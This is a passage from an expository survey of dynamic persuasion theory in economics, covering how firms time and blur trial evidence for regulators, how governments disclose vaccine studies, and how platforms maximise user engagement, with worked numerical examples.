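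Higher testing costs always hurt the regulator when the firm knows no more than the regulator does, because the firm gives up sooner. But if the firm has private information, higher costs can help the regulator by discouraging firms with poor prospects from pretending to have good ones. McClellan suggests this as a reason to make drug companies pay for their own trials instead of having the government fund them.

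## Does it ever pay to blur or hold back evidence?

In the approval models, the firm chose when to end its trial, and the regulator saw every result. Suppose the firm can also choose what the regulator sees, for example by adding noise to the results, reporting only whether they are good or bad, or saying nothing for months and then publishing a batch. Urgun and Whitmeyer study a sender who has both powers. She commits in advance to a rule for reporting and a rule for stopping, and the receiver makes a single decision when she stops. Her only information about the state is the evidence collected so far. Waiting until date τ costs her c(τ), where c is convex, so each further month costs at least as much as the last.

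In the static model, the firm gained by blurring its test. When evidence arrives gradually, the firm can do almost as well by stopping before the truth is clear. Urgun and Whitmeyer prove that blurring then adds nothing, provided that the public never learns faster than the raw evidence would allow.

Full transparency in this sense does not protect the regulator, because a firm that publishes everything can still stop as soon as the belief reaches the approval threshold.

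### Blurring never saves time on average

For someone who sees all the evidence, the log-odds in favour of the truth grow by κ²/2 per unit of time on average. A public report consists of that evidence, processed in some way and perhaps mixed with noise that has nothing to do with the state. Processing cannot make evidence point more strongly to the truth on average, a fact that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. So if p̂ is the public's belief, and Ψ(p) is again the expected log-odds in favour of the truth at belief p,

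E[Ψ(p̂_τ)] − Ψ(p₀) ≤ (κ²/2) E[τ].

Under full transparency, the two sides are equal, as in the earlier formula for expected time, so no public policy reaches a given distribution of final beliefs faster on average than full transparency does.

If every month of delay costs the same, the expected cost depends only on the average delay, so this result rules out any gain from blurring or holding back evidence. The firm that paid 0.05 a year for its trials, for example, could not have gained from any noise, silence or summary. This conclusion holds without the condition on how fast the public learns.

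### Why the spread of stopping times matters

If later months cost more than earlier ones, the expected cost no longer depends only on the average delay. A trial that always lasts two years then costs less on average than one that is equally likely to end immediately or last four years. The sender therefore wants the stopping time to vary as little as possible.

The sender in the earlier example starts at a belief of 1/2, tosses a coin, and either stops at once or waits until the belief reaches 1/4 or 3/4. In the drug example, half of the trials end immediately and the other half take 110 patients on average, so the overall average is 55.

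In 1969, David Root described a steadier rule that produces the same distribution of final beliefs. The sender stops whenever the belief reaches 1/4 or 3/4, and from about the 41st patient onwards, she also stops if it is at 1/2. The average is still 55 patients, but the standard deviation falls from 83 patients to 25.

Root's rule assigns each belief a cutoff date (possibly never) and stops the evidence the first time the receiver holds that belief on or after its date. The sender fixes all the dates in advance. Urgun and Whitmeyer use a theorem by Cox, Obłój and Touzi to show that, among transparent rules that produce a given distribution of final beliefs, Root's has the lowest expected cost for every convex cost function.

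A firm with rising costs would adopt a rule of this shape anyway. As the cost per year rises during the trial, the belief at which the firm gives up rises too. For each low belief, there is therefore a date from which the firm stops if it holds that belief.

### Disclosure clocks

Root's rule is the best of the transparent rules, but we still have to compare it with policies that blur the evidence. Urgun and Whitmeyer make this comparison with what they call a disclosure clock. The clock is based on a hypothetical second trial that runs at the same speed as the firm's and publishes everything. The clock reading C at date t is the time this trial would need to reach the belief the public actually holds at t, when the two beliefs follow the same path.

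| What the firm publishes | Clock reading after t months |
|---|---|
| Every result immediately | t |
| Every result, with added noise as large as the variation between patients | t/2 |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Every result, in quarterly batches | Date of the last batch |

A policy is clock-dominated if the clock C never exceeds calendar time t, at any date or on any path. All four policies in the table are clock-dominated.

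Some policies violate clock domination, even though the public can never know more than the firm. At any single date, the public's belief is less spread out than the firm's, which is all a static model requires. But clock domination is a condition on whole paths of beliefs. A report can guarantee that the public's belief reaches one of two levels by a fixed date, while a belief that follows the raw evidence sometimes stays between those levels for much longer.

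### What the theorem says

By the theorem, for any clock-dominated policy with a finite average duration, some transparent stopping rule produces the same distribution of final beliefs at no higher expected cost, whatever the convex cost function. If the sender's payoff depends only on the final belief and the delay cost, she therefore loses nothing by publishing all the evidence as it arrives and choosing only when to stop. This holds for any bounded payoff from the final belief, not just when a regulator has a single approval threshold.

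The proof combines the earlier steps. Suppose the policy stops at τ, when the clock reads U. Clock domination means that U is never later than τ. The imaginary transparent trial, stopped at U, ends with the same distribution of beliefs as the original policy. Root's rule produces that distribution too, with the same average time as U and no more spread. If R is the time at which Root's rule stops, then

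E[c(R)] ≤ E[c(U)] ≤ E[c(τ)].

If cost always rises with time and the clock is sometimes behind the calendar when the sender stops, the second inequality is strict and blurring makes her strictly worse off. The transparent rule also meets any deadline that the original policy always met.

Under a stricter version of the clock condition, Urgun and Whitmeyer extend the result to a receiver who can also choose when to stop.

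### A one-bit report that beats transparency

The first version of their paper, from December 2025, stated that garbling never helps under a convex cost and did not require the clock condition. The September 2026 revision adds the condition and gives an example of what can happen without it.

In a drug-trial version of the example, the prior is 1/2, the regulator approves at a belief of 0.66, and the firm treats about 74 patients a year. The firm publishes nothing for a year, then reports only whether the results so far favour the drug.

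With 74 patients, the report is good with probability 2/3 if the drug works and 1/3 if it is useless. A good report therefore raises the regulator's belief that the drug works to 2/3, which is just enough for approval, and a bad report lowers it to 1/3. The two reports are equally likely, so the firm wins approval with probability 1/2.

If the firm published everything instead, the belief would have only about a 0.45 probability of reaching 0.66 within the year. The firm would stop as soon as the belief reached 0.66, so it would never get results much stronger than it needs. It would also gain nothing from results that favour the drug but leave the belief below 0.66 all year. The one-bit report pools these weak results with strong ones, and their average is high enough for approval.

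A firm that could extend the trial at little cost would not need this, so the example includes a deadline. Suppose that delay is free for 1.05 years, and that its cost then rises so steeply that it equals the whole value of approval 18 days later. No transparent rule can then earn more than 0.47, the chance that the belief reaches 0.66 within 1.1 years. The one-bit report earns almost 0.5.

In the paper, the sender releases a noisy signal of the bit instead of announcing it outright. The signal becomes clear within days, and she stops when the belief reaches 0.66 or 0.34. The belief therefore moves continuously, so a disclosure clock exists, but it sometimes runs ahead of the calendar. If the regulator saw the raw evidence, its belief would take 0.57 years on average to reach either level, but in about 13 percent of trials it would take more than 1.05 years. The one-bit report is necessarily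 slower on average, but it almost never takes much longer than a year. When missing a deadline carries a steep penalty, avoiding long delays matters more than keeping the average time short.

Urgun and Whitmeyer's condition excludes certain rapid releases of evidence, which they consider pathological. That label seems too strong, because a firm that treats a fixed number of patients and then announces only whether the drug passed would also violate the condition, and this is a normal way to report a trial. The theorem covers senders who pass on evidence late, with noise or in batches of raw results, but not a sender who condenses a long record into a verdict just before a deadline.

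### Saving good news for later

In the one-bit example, the firm gained by using strong results to make up for weak ones. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025) study the same trade-off in *Persuading while Learning*, where the sender learns privately and faces a new receiver in every period.

Their example is a government that wants people to take a new vaccine, whether it is moderately or highly effective, and prefers that they take it early. People take it only if they are confident enough that it is highly effective. Studies arrive one at a time, at no cost to the government, which commits in advance to a rule for what it will disclose after each. The government does just as well if it discloses only a recommendation to take the vaccine or not. Once people follow a recommendation to take it, the government reveals nothing more, and everyone who arrives later takes it too.

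Suppose there are two studies, the prior is 1/2, and people adopt once their belief reaches 0.72. The first study gives the right answer with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 4/5. Adoption in the first period is worth 1, and adoption in the second is worth w. Solving the example gives three possible policies.

| Policy in the first period | Chance of adoption in period 1 | Chance of adoption in period 2 | Best when w is |
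|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade as often as possible | 0.53 | 0 | Below 0.69 |
| Persuade less often | 0.33 | 0.29 | Between 0.69 and 0.955 |
| Say nothing | 0 | 0.64 | Above 0.955 |

(The paper gives 0.43 as the chance of adoption in period 1 for the middle policy and 0.618 as the lower cutoff. With w = 0.9, that policy would earn 0.56, and the one in the table earns 0.59.)

After a good first study, the government's belief is 0.75, only slightly above the 0.72 it needs. It can therefore recommend the vaccine after every good study and about 6 percent of bad ones. The remaining cases then all had a bad first study. Even a good second study raises the belief in those cases only to 4/7, about 0.57, so nobody else adopts.

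If the government waits instead, two good studies raise its belief to 12/13, or 0.92. This strong evidence makes up for weaker cases, so the government can also recommend the vaccine whenever only the second study is good, and in 78 percent of cases where only the first is good. A transparent government would persuade people half the time in the first period and never in the second.

### Why the sender may hold back her strongest evidence

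A government that wants to persuade some people now and others later must choose which cases to use first. Suppose the first study leaves the government's belief equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and people adopt when their own belief reaches 3/4. To persuade as often as possible, the government recommends adoption whenever its belief is above 1/2, which happens half the time. People follow the recommendation because beliefs between 1/2 and 1 average 3/4. If the government wants to persuade only 20 percent of the time, it does best to recommend adoption when its belief is between 0.65 and 0.85, and to make no recommendation above 0.85, where its evidence is strongest.

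The reason is that cases near the threshold are enough for now, and the strongest cases are most useful later, because each can make up for more weak ones. Arieli and colleagues prove that some policy of this interval form is optimal if the sender's learning preserves the ranking of who is better informed: if one person is better informed than another today, and both then learn in the same way, the first is still better informed tomorrow. This is true when the studies are independent given the state, and when the belief follows a random walk, moving one step up or down a fixed ladder of values each period.

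Without this property, the best policy may not be an interval. Suppose the threshold is 2/3 and the sender's belief is 1/3, 1/2 or 3/4, with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. At 1/2, she will learn the truth tomorrow, and at the other two beliefs she will learn nothing more. Adoption tomorrow is worth 3/4 as much as adoption today. The best interval policy is to recommend adoption today at 1/2 and 3/4, which gives her 6/7, or about 0.857. Her best policy overall is to recommend it today at 1/3 and 3/4 but wait at 1/2, because that is the only belief at which she will learn more. This gives her 0.875.

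Suppose the first study again leaves the sender's belief equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the second study reveals the truth with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. Waiting can then help her only if q is strictly between 0 and 1. If q is 0, she gains nothing by waiting. If q is 1, every case she holds back turns out to be certainly good or certainly bad. The total chance of adoption over the two periods is then the prior divided by the threshold, however much she persuades in the first, so she should persuade as often as possible straight away. For an intermediate case, take q = 0.3, with a threshold of 3/4 and second-period adoption worth 0.96. She then does best to say nothing in the first period.

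### When should a sender who discounts be transparent?

Arieli and colleagues also ask when the sender should persuade as often as possible in every period. For a random walk, this policy is almost the same as full transparency. The sender can reveal her belief in every period until it is one step below the threshold. If the next step up would take it past the threshold, she also recommends adoption after a few of the downward steps, so that her recommendation brings the receiver's belief exactly to the threshold. If the step up would land exactly on the threshold, she doesn't need to do this and is transparent until adoption.

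They prove that this policy is optimal if the sender is impatient enough. With evenly spaced rungs and the threshold on one of them, her discount factor must be at most 1/2, meaning that she values adoption next period at most half as much as adoption now. If signals are independent and right with probability s, the threshold is 1/2, and the prior is below it, the limit is 2s² − 2s + 1, which is 0.625 for s = 0.75 and 0.82 for s = 0.9.

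The limit comes from how much a strong case gains by waiting. On a ladder with evenly spaced steps, a case two steps below the threshold may be only one step below it next period, so a strong case can then make up for twice as many weak ones. A discount factor of 1/2 cancels this gain.

This condition is hard to meet when evidence arrives in small pieces. If each period is a week and brings little news, the sender must care half as much about adoption next week as about adoption now. Arieli and colleagues leave open whether a more patient sender who starts with no private information should also be transparent.

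For continuous evidence and a sender with no deadline, a short argument shows that she should. Let r be her discount rate and l the receiver's threshold. In the hospital model, we found that the discounted chance of reaching l under full transparency is H(p₀)/H(l), where H(p) = p^a(1−p)^(1−a). Let P be the sender's own belief. Two facts about H are enough:

- H is increasing and convex. At the dates when the sender recommends adoption, her belief P must average at least l, or the receiver would not follow. So H(P) must average at least H(l).
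- The discounted value e^(−rt)H(P) does not rise on average, because that is the equation H was built to solve.

If τ is the date of her recommendation, the two facts together give

H(l) E[e^(−rτ)] ≤ E[e^(−rτ)H(P_τ)] ≤ H(p₀).

So no way of blurring or delaying the evidence gives the sender a higher discounted chance of adoption than H(p₀)/H(l), which she gets by being transparent. The same argument works for a random walk with no final period if the threshold is one of the values the walk can take.

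The argument holds without the clock condition, although Urgun and Whitmeyer's theorem does not cover discounting. A discounted payoff falls quickly at first and more slowly later, which is the opposite of a convex cost. A sender who discounts gains more from a success that comes early than she loses from one that comes late by the same amount, so she doesn't mind that stopping times vary under transparency. The one-bit report avoids long delays, but that is worth little to her.

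The result also depends on the belief stopping exactly at the threshold. In the two-study example, a good first study raises the belief to 0.75, past the threshold of 0.72, and the excess is wasted unless the sender pools that case with weaker ones. A patient government could therefore gain by waiting in that example.

A sender who already has private evidence can have strong cases from the start. Suppose her belief follows a random walk with very small, even steps. In most cases it starts two steps below the threshold, but in a few she already knows that the state is high. Suppose also that there are just enough of these strong cases to make up, next period, for all the weak cases that have moved up a step by then. The strong cases can make up for only a quarter of the weak cases if she acts now, but for half if she waits until next period.

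Let δ be the discount factor and v the value of a case one step below the threshold, so that v = δ(1 + v²)/2. Acting now earns about 1/4 + 3v²/4, and waiting one period earns about δ(1 + v³)/2. When δ = 0.9, acting now earns about 0.545 and waiting earns about 0.561. The two are equal when δ is √2/2, or about 0.71. Arieli and colleagues prove that for any higher δ, there are starting beliefs from which the sender does better by holding back. A firm that ran several private studies before its public trial could be in this position.

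## What changes when the receiver can decide early?

In the models of one-off decisions so far, the receiver could decide only after the sender stopped producing evidence or applied for approval. Now suppose the regulator can approve or reject the drug on any day, and each year it spends following the trial costs it k. It waits only as long as the evidence still to come is worth that cost.

Let U(p) be the most the regulator can earn by deciding at belief p, which in the drug case is the larger of p and 1 − p. If the trial will end at a random date τ, then at every earlier date t we need

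E[U(p_τ) − k(τ − t)] ≥ U(p_t),

where the average uses what the regulator knows at t. The firm's favourite plan, which ends at a belief of 0 or 0.5, fails this test on the first day, because it is worth nothing to the regulator.

A promise of future evidence can change what the regulator does today, so commitment can help the firm here, though it was worthless when the firm sold its drug to a hospital. If the firm promises to keep providing evidence until the belief reaches 0.6, the regulator will be right 80 percent of the time, which may well justify the wait. But once the belief reaches 0.5, the firm would like to stop and get its approval. If the regulator expects that, it won't wait for the evidence in the first place.

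### Can a firm that makes no promises get a hearing?

Che and colleagues study this problem when neither side can commit to anything. The sender loses c per unit of time while producing evidence, and the receiver loses the same amount while following it. The sender can also pause, which involves no loss and doesn't end the game.

Evidence in their model arrives as separate pieces of news. At belief p, the firm can look for news that would move the belief to any level q it likes, and such news arrives at the rate

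λp(1−p)/|q − p|.

Here λ caps how much evidence the firm can produce, and we set it to 1 a year. At a belief of p = 0.3, conclusive proof that the drug works arrives at a rate of 0.3 a year, while news just strong enough to lift the belief to 0.5 arrives at a rate of 1.05 a year. Until news arrives, the belief drifts the other way at the rate λp(1−p). This rate is the same however strong the news the firm is looking for, because stronger news moves the belief further but comes proportionally less often.

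Che and colleagues show that the sender needs only three kinds of experiment. She can build confidence, as they call it, by looking for proof that the drug is useless. The belief falls to 0 if she finds it and otherwise climbs steadily. She can spend confidence by looking for a breakthrough that would win approval at once, and the belief falls as long as she finds none. Or she can split her effort equally between the two searches, which keeps the belief constant until one of them succeeds.

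For any positive cost, there is an equilibrium in which no persuasion occurs. The regulator approves if its belief is 0.5 or more and otherwise rejects at once. Since the firm has only an instant to change the regulator's mind, it chooses the kind of news that could do so most quickly, which is news that raises the belief to exactly 0.5. At that belief the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting, so it gains nothing from such news and is right not to wait for it.

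If costs are low enough, there are also equilibria in which the regulator listens. Suppose the regulator approves only at 0.6 and expects the firm to build confidence until then. If the firm pauses at 0.5, hoping for early approval, the regulator assumes the pause is brief and keeps waiting. The firm gains nothing by pausing, so it carries on as the regulator expected, without having to promise to do so.

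The table shows what happens when the starting belief is 0.3, listening and testing each cost 0.05 a year, and approval is worth 1 to the firm.

| Regulator approves at | Chance of approval | Regulator is right | Average years | Firm's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 (not an equilibrium) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
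| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 1.30 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The firm has to offer only a little more than in the static model. A target of about 0.533 is enough to make the regulator wait, or 0.506 if the costs fall to 0.01 a year.

As the costs vanish, the target can be anything between 0.5 and 1. The firm's payoff then ranges from 0.6, the static optimum, down to 0.3, which it gets if it reveals everything. The regulator's payoff ranges from 0.7 to 1. The two payoffs add up to 1.3 in all these equilibria, so the regulator gains whatever the firm loses. The collapse, which gives the firm 0 and the regulator 0.7, is still an equilibrium.

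The firm's payoff cannot fall between 0 and roughly 0.3. If the regulator is willing to wait at all, the firm can split its effort between seeking conclusive proof that the drug works and conclusive proof that it doesn't. This takes two years on average and wins approval for every drug that works.

The target also affects which experiments the firm uses. From a belief of 0.3 with a target of 0.6, building confidence takes 0.88 years on average, while splitting the effort takes 1.43. From a belief of 0.5 with a target of 0.99, building confidence takes 2.8 years and splitting takes 2.0. Che and colleagues find that building confidence is faster from every starting belief only if the target is below about 0.943.

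They add that the same reasoning works when the belief is a diffusion. Solving that version with κ = 1 and a cost of 0.05 a year for each side gives possible approval thresholds between about 0.52 and 0.865 for a drug that starts at 0.3. With a lower threshold, the trial isn't worth following. The upper limit is where the regulator would stop a trial that it ran itself, so it would never wait beyond that point.

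Henry and Ottaviani's model without commitment has only one equilibrium because their firm cannot pause without abandoning the drug, so the regulator can always wait for more evidence. Whether a sender can pause and resume determines whether the theory predicts one outcome or a range. When it predicts a range, it doesn't identify which outcome to expect. The theory explains how a salesperson with a good product and an interested customer can fail to have a conversation, but not how often this happens.

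### When the sender wants the decision to come later

The firm in that model dislikes delay, but many senders want it. For example, a company whose drug is already on the market wants a regulator who is considering withdrawing it to wait. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies a receiver with a real option, the right to take an irreversible action at a time of his choosing. Acting at date t earns him θX_t − I, where I is a fixed cost, X is a quantity everyone can see, such as the size of a market, and θ is an unknown quality that is either high or low. The percentage changes in X are random. The sender can test θ in any way and as fast as she likes, but she must disclose what she finds.

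A two-year example, simpler than theirs, shows the effect of commitment. A drug is on the market, and the regulator thinks it is safe with probability 1/3. Each year of sales is worth 1 to the regulator if the drug is safe and −1 if it is harmful. The regulator can permanently recall the drug at the start of each year. Whether or not the drug is safe, the firm earns 1 from sales in the first year and 0.5 in the second, when a rival product arrives.

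With no further evidence, the regulator recalls the drug immediately. Suppose the firm can commit to staying silent for a year and then revealing everything. The regulator expects to lose 1/3 in the first year and gain 1/3 in the second, when the drug stays on sale only if it is safe, so it is just willing to wait. The firm earns 1 + 0.5/3, or about 1.17, and no other plan gives it more.

Without commitment, the firm would break this promise. At the start of the second year, it would prefer a weaker test that raises the belief to 1/2 with probability 2/3 and otherwise shows that the drug is harmful. The regulator gains nothing from such a test and foresees the switch, so it won't wait. The firm therefore has to run the weak test straight away. The drug survives with probability 2/3, and the firm earns only 1.

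Orlov and colleagues call this behaviour pipetting. In their continuous model, a strongly biased sender stays silent while the receiver is content to wait. Whenever he is about to act, she releases just enough information to have the highest possible chance of stopping him. On average, he gains nothing from this information.

The promise becomes credible if the two sides' interests are close enough. Suppose lawsuits would make a harmful drug unprofitable for the firm in the second year. The firm then wants to know the truth by that time and will reveal it without being bound to, so it gets the same outcome as with commitment. Orlov and colleagues prove that this happens in their model whenever the sender's bias is small, and that the receiver benefits from the sender's information only in that case. With a larger bias, the sender may pipet information at first, releasing it in small amounts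 until the receiver is willing to wait for the full disclosure that the sender will eventually want to make.

They suggest that drug companies hand trials to contract research organisations partly to bind themselves. If so, outsourced trials should be more informative than in-house ones but come later. Their evidence is anecdotes about particular drugs and recalls, which show that the pattern occurs but not that commitment is the reason for it.

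A sender who wants the decision sooner has the opposite problem. Suppose head office is considering a launch that a product manager wants. When head office is close to launching, the manager would like to release some evidence to persuade it. Head office expects this and waits for the evidence, which makes the manager want to release it even earlier, and so on. In equilibrium the manager reveals everything at once, good or bad. For some starting beliefs, this is worse for the manager than having no evidence to offer.

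*Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024) describes another case in which a sender can benefit from commitment. An employer watches a worker's performance, a diffusion whose drift depends on the worker's ability and effort, and chooses when to decide on a promotion. The worker knows her ability and works harder than her pay alone would justify in order to look good. This extra effort makes performance more revealing, so the employer sets a stricter standard, and promotion becomes less likely. A patient worker would do better if she could commit to ignoring the prospect of promotion when choosing her effort.

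In *Accelerator and Brake* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the sender wants the receiver to keep working on a project for a while, but to stop before it runs into a dead end. Only the sender knows what success would pay. Her best policy is to disclose information at most twice, early on to encourage him to continue and later to get him to stop.

### Choosing the decision and its date together

*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2026) gives a general method for senders who care about both what the receiver decides and when. The sender can release any amount of information at any speed, limited only by the receiver's willingness to wait.

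The sender can merge all the messages after which the receiver would keep waiting into a single message to wait. If the receiver learned only that one of those messages had come, he would know less and have less to gain by acting, so he would still wait. The sender then chooses how likely each combination of final belief and decision date should be. At every date, the receiver's average payoff from waiting, across the cases still undecided, must be at least what he would get by acting immediately on the average belief in those cases.

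The second step puts a price on this constraint. Let V(p,t) and U(p,t) be what the sender and the receiver earn if he decides at belief p and date t, and let Λ(t) be the total price of the constraints at all dates up to t. The sender then acts as if her payoff were

V(p,t) + Λ(t)U(p,t) − G_t(p),

where G_t is linear in p. The second term rewards her for information that is valuable to the receiver, since the prospect of it keeps him waiting at earlier dates. The third term subtracts what the same case adds to his payoff from acting at those dates. We can now draw this function for every date on one graph and lay a single straight line over all the curves. Under the best plan, the receiver decides only at beliefs and dates where a curve touches the line. This is the concave envelope again, with time included. Λ itself comes from a differential equation in one variable.

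One of their applications involves a prosecutor who wants a conviction and also gains from a long trial. Suppose the jury initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and measure time so that one unit of delay lowers the jury's payoff by as much as a correct verdict raises it. A conviction is worth 1 to the prosecutor. Each unit of delay adds 1.5 to the prosecutor's payoff if the trial ends in conviction and 0.5 if it ends in acquittal.

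The prosecutor first presents evidence that clears the defendant in 40 percent of cases and leaves the jury at 0.5 in the rest. The prosecutor then searches only for proof of innocence, at a speed that makes it arrive at a rate of 1. While none arrives, the jury's belief in guilt rises as e^t/2, which makes waiting just worthwhile. If the jury convicts at date T, the prosecutor expects to earn

0.6[0.5 + e^(−T)(T + 0.5)],

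which is largest at T = 0.5. The jury then convicts at a belief of 0.82. The chance of conviction is 0.36, much lower than the static 0.6, but because of the longer trials the prosecutor's payoff is 0.66 instead of 0.60. The jury does no better than if it acquitted everyone on the first day.

The prosecutor looks for evidence of innocence because that makes acquittals come early and convictions come late, when convictions are worth most. If delay raised the value of an acquittal more than that of a conviction, for instance by leading to a plea bargain, the prosecutor would look for evidence of guilt instead.

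### How a sender can bind herself with early evidence

The jury is indifferent between waiting and deciding at every moment of this trial, which makes the prosecutor's plan credible. The jury will keep waiting only if a new plan is worth at least as much to it as an immediate verdict. The old plan is worth exactly that much, so the prosecutor can't switch to one that is worse for the jury and has no reason to change course. Koh and colleagues rely on a related 2026 result for discrete time, which shows that a sender with full control of the information can always reach her best outcome without long-term commitment. If her original plan would make waiting worth more to the receiver than acting immediately, she can release extra information along the way to make acting immediately more attractive to him.

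We can see how this works in the recall example. Under the plan to stay silent for a year, the regulator becomes keener to wait as the disclosure approaches, because it has already borne most of the cost. That is what tempts the firm to offer less. Now let the regulator recall the drug on any day, and let the firm confirm some safe drugs during the first year, at a pace that makes the belief in the unconfirmed ones fall as

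p_t = (1 − t)/(3 − 2t).

Halfway through the year, the firm has confirmed a third of the safe drugs, and the regulator's belief that any unconfirmed drug is safe has dropped from 1/3 to 1/4. Throughout the year, the regulator is only just willing to wait. At the end, only harmful drugs remain unconfirmed, and the regulator recalls them. The firm still earns 1.17 without ever having to keep a promise it would rather break.

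This remedy isn't available in the model of Orlov and colleagues, where the value of acting also depends on how X will move. The sender would sometimes need to release information about X's future movements early, and she doesn't have that information.

### What if one side is more patient?

Whether the sender should release information gradually or all at once can depend on which of the two is more impatient. In *Getting the Agent to Wait* (Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh, 2024), the sender earns a steady payoff for as long as the receiver stays, while the receiver wants an answer soon, and both discount the future.

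Suppose the receiver thinks the two states are equally likely and a correct decision is worth 1 to him. Deciding now is worth 0.5, so he will wait only if waiting is worth at least that much. The sender could reveal the truth on a fixed date, or at a random date with the same chance of an answer every day. The table gives her payoff in each case if she makes him wait as long as he will tolerate.

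| Receiver's discount rate | Sender's discount rate | Fixed date | Sender's payoff | Average random date | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 10% a year | 3.5 years | 2.93 | 5 years | 3.33 |
| 10% a year | 20% a year | 6.9 years | 3.75 | 10 years | 3.33 |

An impatient receiver highly values the chance of an early answer and hardly distinguishes between two distant dates. The sender can therefore give him a lottery in which the answer may come early or very late. An impatient sender doesn't want this, because if the answer comes early, she loses the part of the flow that she values most. Saeedi and colleagues prove that with a shared prior, the sender reveals information gradually if the receiver is less patient than she is, and abruptly after a delay if she is less patient than the receiver.

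They assume that the sender can commit, and point out that this assumption often matters. In the second row, after five years of silence, waiting is worth 0.82 to the receiver and deciding now is still worth only 0.5, so the sender would be tempted to postpone the answer. The remedy of Koh and colleagues works here too. The sender can let partial evidence gradually push the receiver's belief away from 0.5, with occasional reversals from one side to the other, so that after five years it is either 0.82 or 0.18. Deciding now is then worth 0.82 as well. Koh and colleagues call these reversals plot twists and say that they create suspense. They also prove that a sender has no use for suspense when both sides' payoffs are suitably convex in time, so that uncertainty about the date doesn't hurt them.

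When the sender and receiver start with different priors, the sender often begins by offering news about the state that the receiver thinks more likely than she does. He expects this news to come soon and values it highly. She thinks she will seldom have to deliver it, so she expects to give up little by using it to keep him from deciding early. Saeedi and colleagues call this "catering to the bias". It always occurs when the receiver is more patient than the sender, and otherwise only when their priors are far enough apart.

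### When speeding up helps both sides

Urgun and Whitmeyer extend their result on transparency to a receiver who can decide whenever he likes and loses a constant amount for each unit of time he waits. The sender still commits to a policy, and she also loses from delay. Clock domination, the condition behind their earlier result, allows a firm to stay silent for a year and then publish the year's results in one batch. With an impatient receiver, they rule this out by requiring that, over every interval, however short, the public learn no faster than the raw evidence arrives. A firm can still stay silent or add noise, but it cannot catch up later.

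Under this condition, the sender can replace any policy with one that publishes everything at full speed and announces when no more evidence is coming. The final beliefs have the same distribution as under the receiver's best response to the original policy, the receiver still wants to stay until the end, and both sides save time. For example, suppose a firm adds noise that halves the speed of learning, and the regulator follows its trial for two years on average. Without the noise, the trial takes one year on average. If waiting costs the regulator 0.05 a year, it saves 0.05, and the firm saves a year of its own costs.

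Catching up would break the argument because full speed would change when the receiver stops, and therefore what he believes when he decides. If a year's results arrive in one batch, he has already waited the year and may as well read to the end. If the same results arrive day by day, he may decide halfway through that he has seen enough.

This result is consistent with the models in which the sender conceals or postpones evidence, because the senders have different goals. The firm in Urgun and Whitmeyer's model wants a favourable decision and pays for every month it takes, so faster evidence that leads to the same final beliefs can only help it. The firm facing a recall earns money from sales every month until the regulator decides. Publishing everything at full speed would save the regulator time but lose the firm those sales.

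## What does a sender do who wants attention?

Online platforms that sell advertising earn money while a user keeps reading, whatever he decides in the end. In early 2022, advertising brought in 97 percent of Facebook's revenue, according to *Attention Capture* by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022). If a platform answers a user's question immediately, he leaves, but if he expects never to get an answer, he won't start reading.

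Hébert and Zhong (2026) work out the best policy for such a sender in *Engagement Maximization*. The receiver can stop and decide whenever he likes, and he loses utility c per unit of time. He can take in only a limited amount of information per unit of time. The sender can choose any process for his beliefs that respects this limit and Bayes's rule, including one with jumps. Her payoff is proportional to the information he processes. If she always sends information at the maximum rate, her payoff is also proportional to the time he spends.

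### Rarer but better answers

Suppose a user is choosing between two phones that are equally likely to suit him better. The right choice is worth 1 to him and the wrong one −1, so choosing now is worth 0 on average. Each hour of reading lowers his payoff by 2. Useful articles arrive at random, at a rate of α an hour, and each recommends the right phone with probability p.

The cap uses entropy, S(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is 0.69 at a belief of 1/2 and 0 at certainty. The user's entropy can fall by at most 1 an hour on average, so

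α[S(½) − S(p)] ≤ 1.

More accurate articles must therefore be rarer. If the user waits for one and follows its advice, his net gain is (2p − 1) − 2/α. The first two rows of the table come from Hébert and Zhong's 2022 draft, and the other two come from solving the same example.

| Article | Accuracy | Average wait | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the user | 0.73 | 7 minutes | 0.24 |
| Rarer and more accurate | 0.92 | 24 minutes | 0.02 |
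| Best for the platform | 0.924 | 25 minutes | 0 |
| Always right | 1 | 42 minutes | −0.39 |

The platform makes the article as rare and as accurate as the user will tolerate. He reads for almost four times as long as he would like and makes a better choice of phone, but he is no better off than if he had tossed a coin at the start.

If the receiver finds it worthwhile to start waiting, he keeps waiting until an article arrives, because his situation doesn't change in the meantime. His belief stays at 1/2, choosing now is still worth 0, and the expected wait is still 25 minutes.

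### Why the receiver gains nothing

The result holds for many other decisions and measures of information. Let U(p) again be what the receiver earns by deciding at belief p, and let χ be the cap. Any policy that he is willing to follow until time τ must satisfy

E[U(p_τ)] − U(p₀) ≥ c E[τ] ≥ (c/χ)(S(p₀) − E[S(p_τ)]).

The left-hand inequality holds because the receiver could decide at the start, and the right-hand one because entropy cannot fall faster than the cap allows. Together they limit which distributions of final beliefs the sender can produce. She can produce any distribution within this limit by holding the receiver's belief at p₀ and letting it jump, at a constant rate, to a belief drawn from that distribution. Hébert and Zhong call this a dilution.

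The receiver gains nothing at the sender's optimum. If he did gain something, she could add a small chance of revealing the whole truth, and he would process more information and still be willing to wait.

This argument holds only if the whole truth takes too long to be worth waiting for. If each hour of waiting reduced the user's payoff by only 1, he would wait 42 minutes for a perfect answer. The platform would then have no more information to give him, and he would keep a gain of 0.31.

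For the same reason, the receiver ends up with more extreme beliefs than he would have chosen. At full capacity, a longer wait means more information, so his final beliefs must lie further from the prior. The user would stop at a belief of 0.27 or 0.73, but the platform keeps him until his belief reaches 0.08 or 0.92. He would choose these more extreme beliefs himself if each hour of waiting reduced his payoff by 0.80 instead of 2. Hébert and Zhong compare this to the "rabbit holes" into which recommendation algorithms lead users, though in their model the extreme beliefs are also more accurate.

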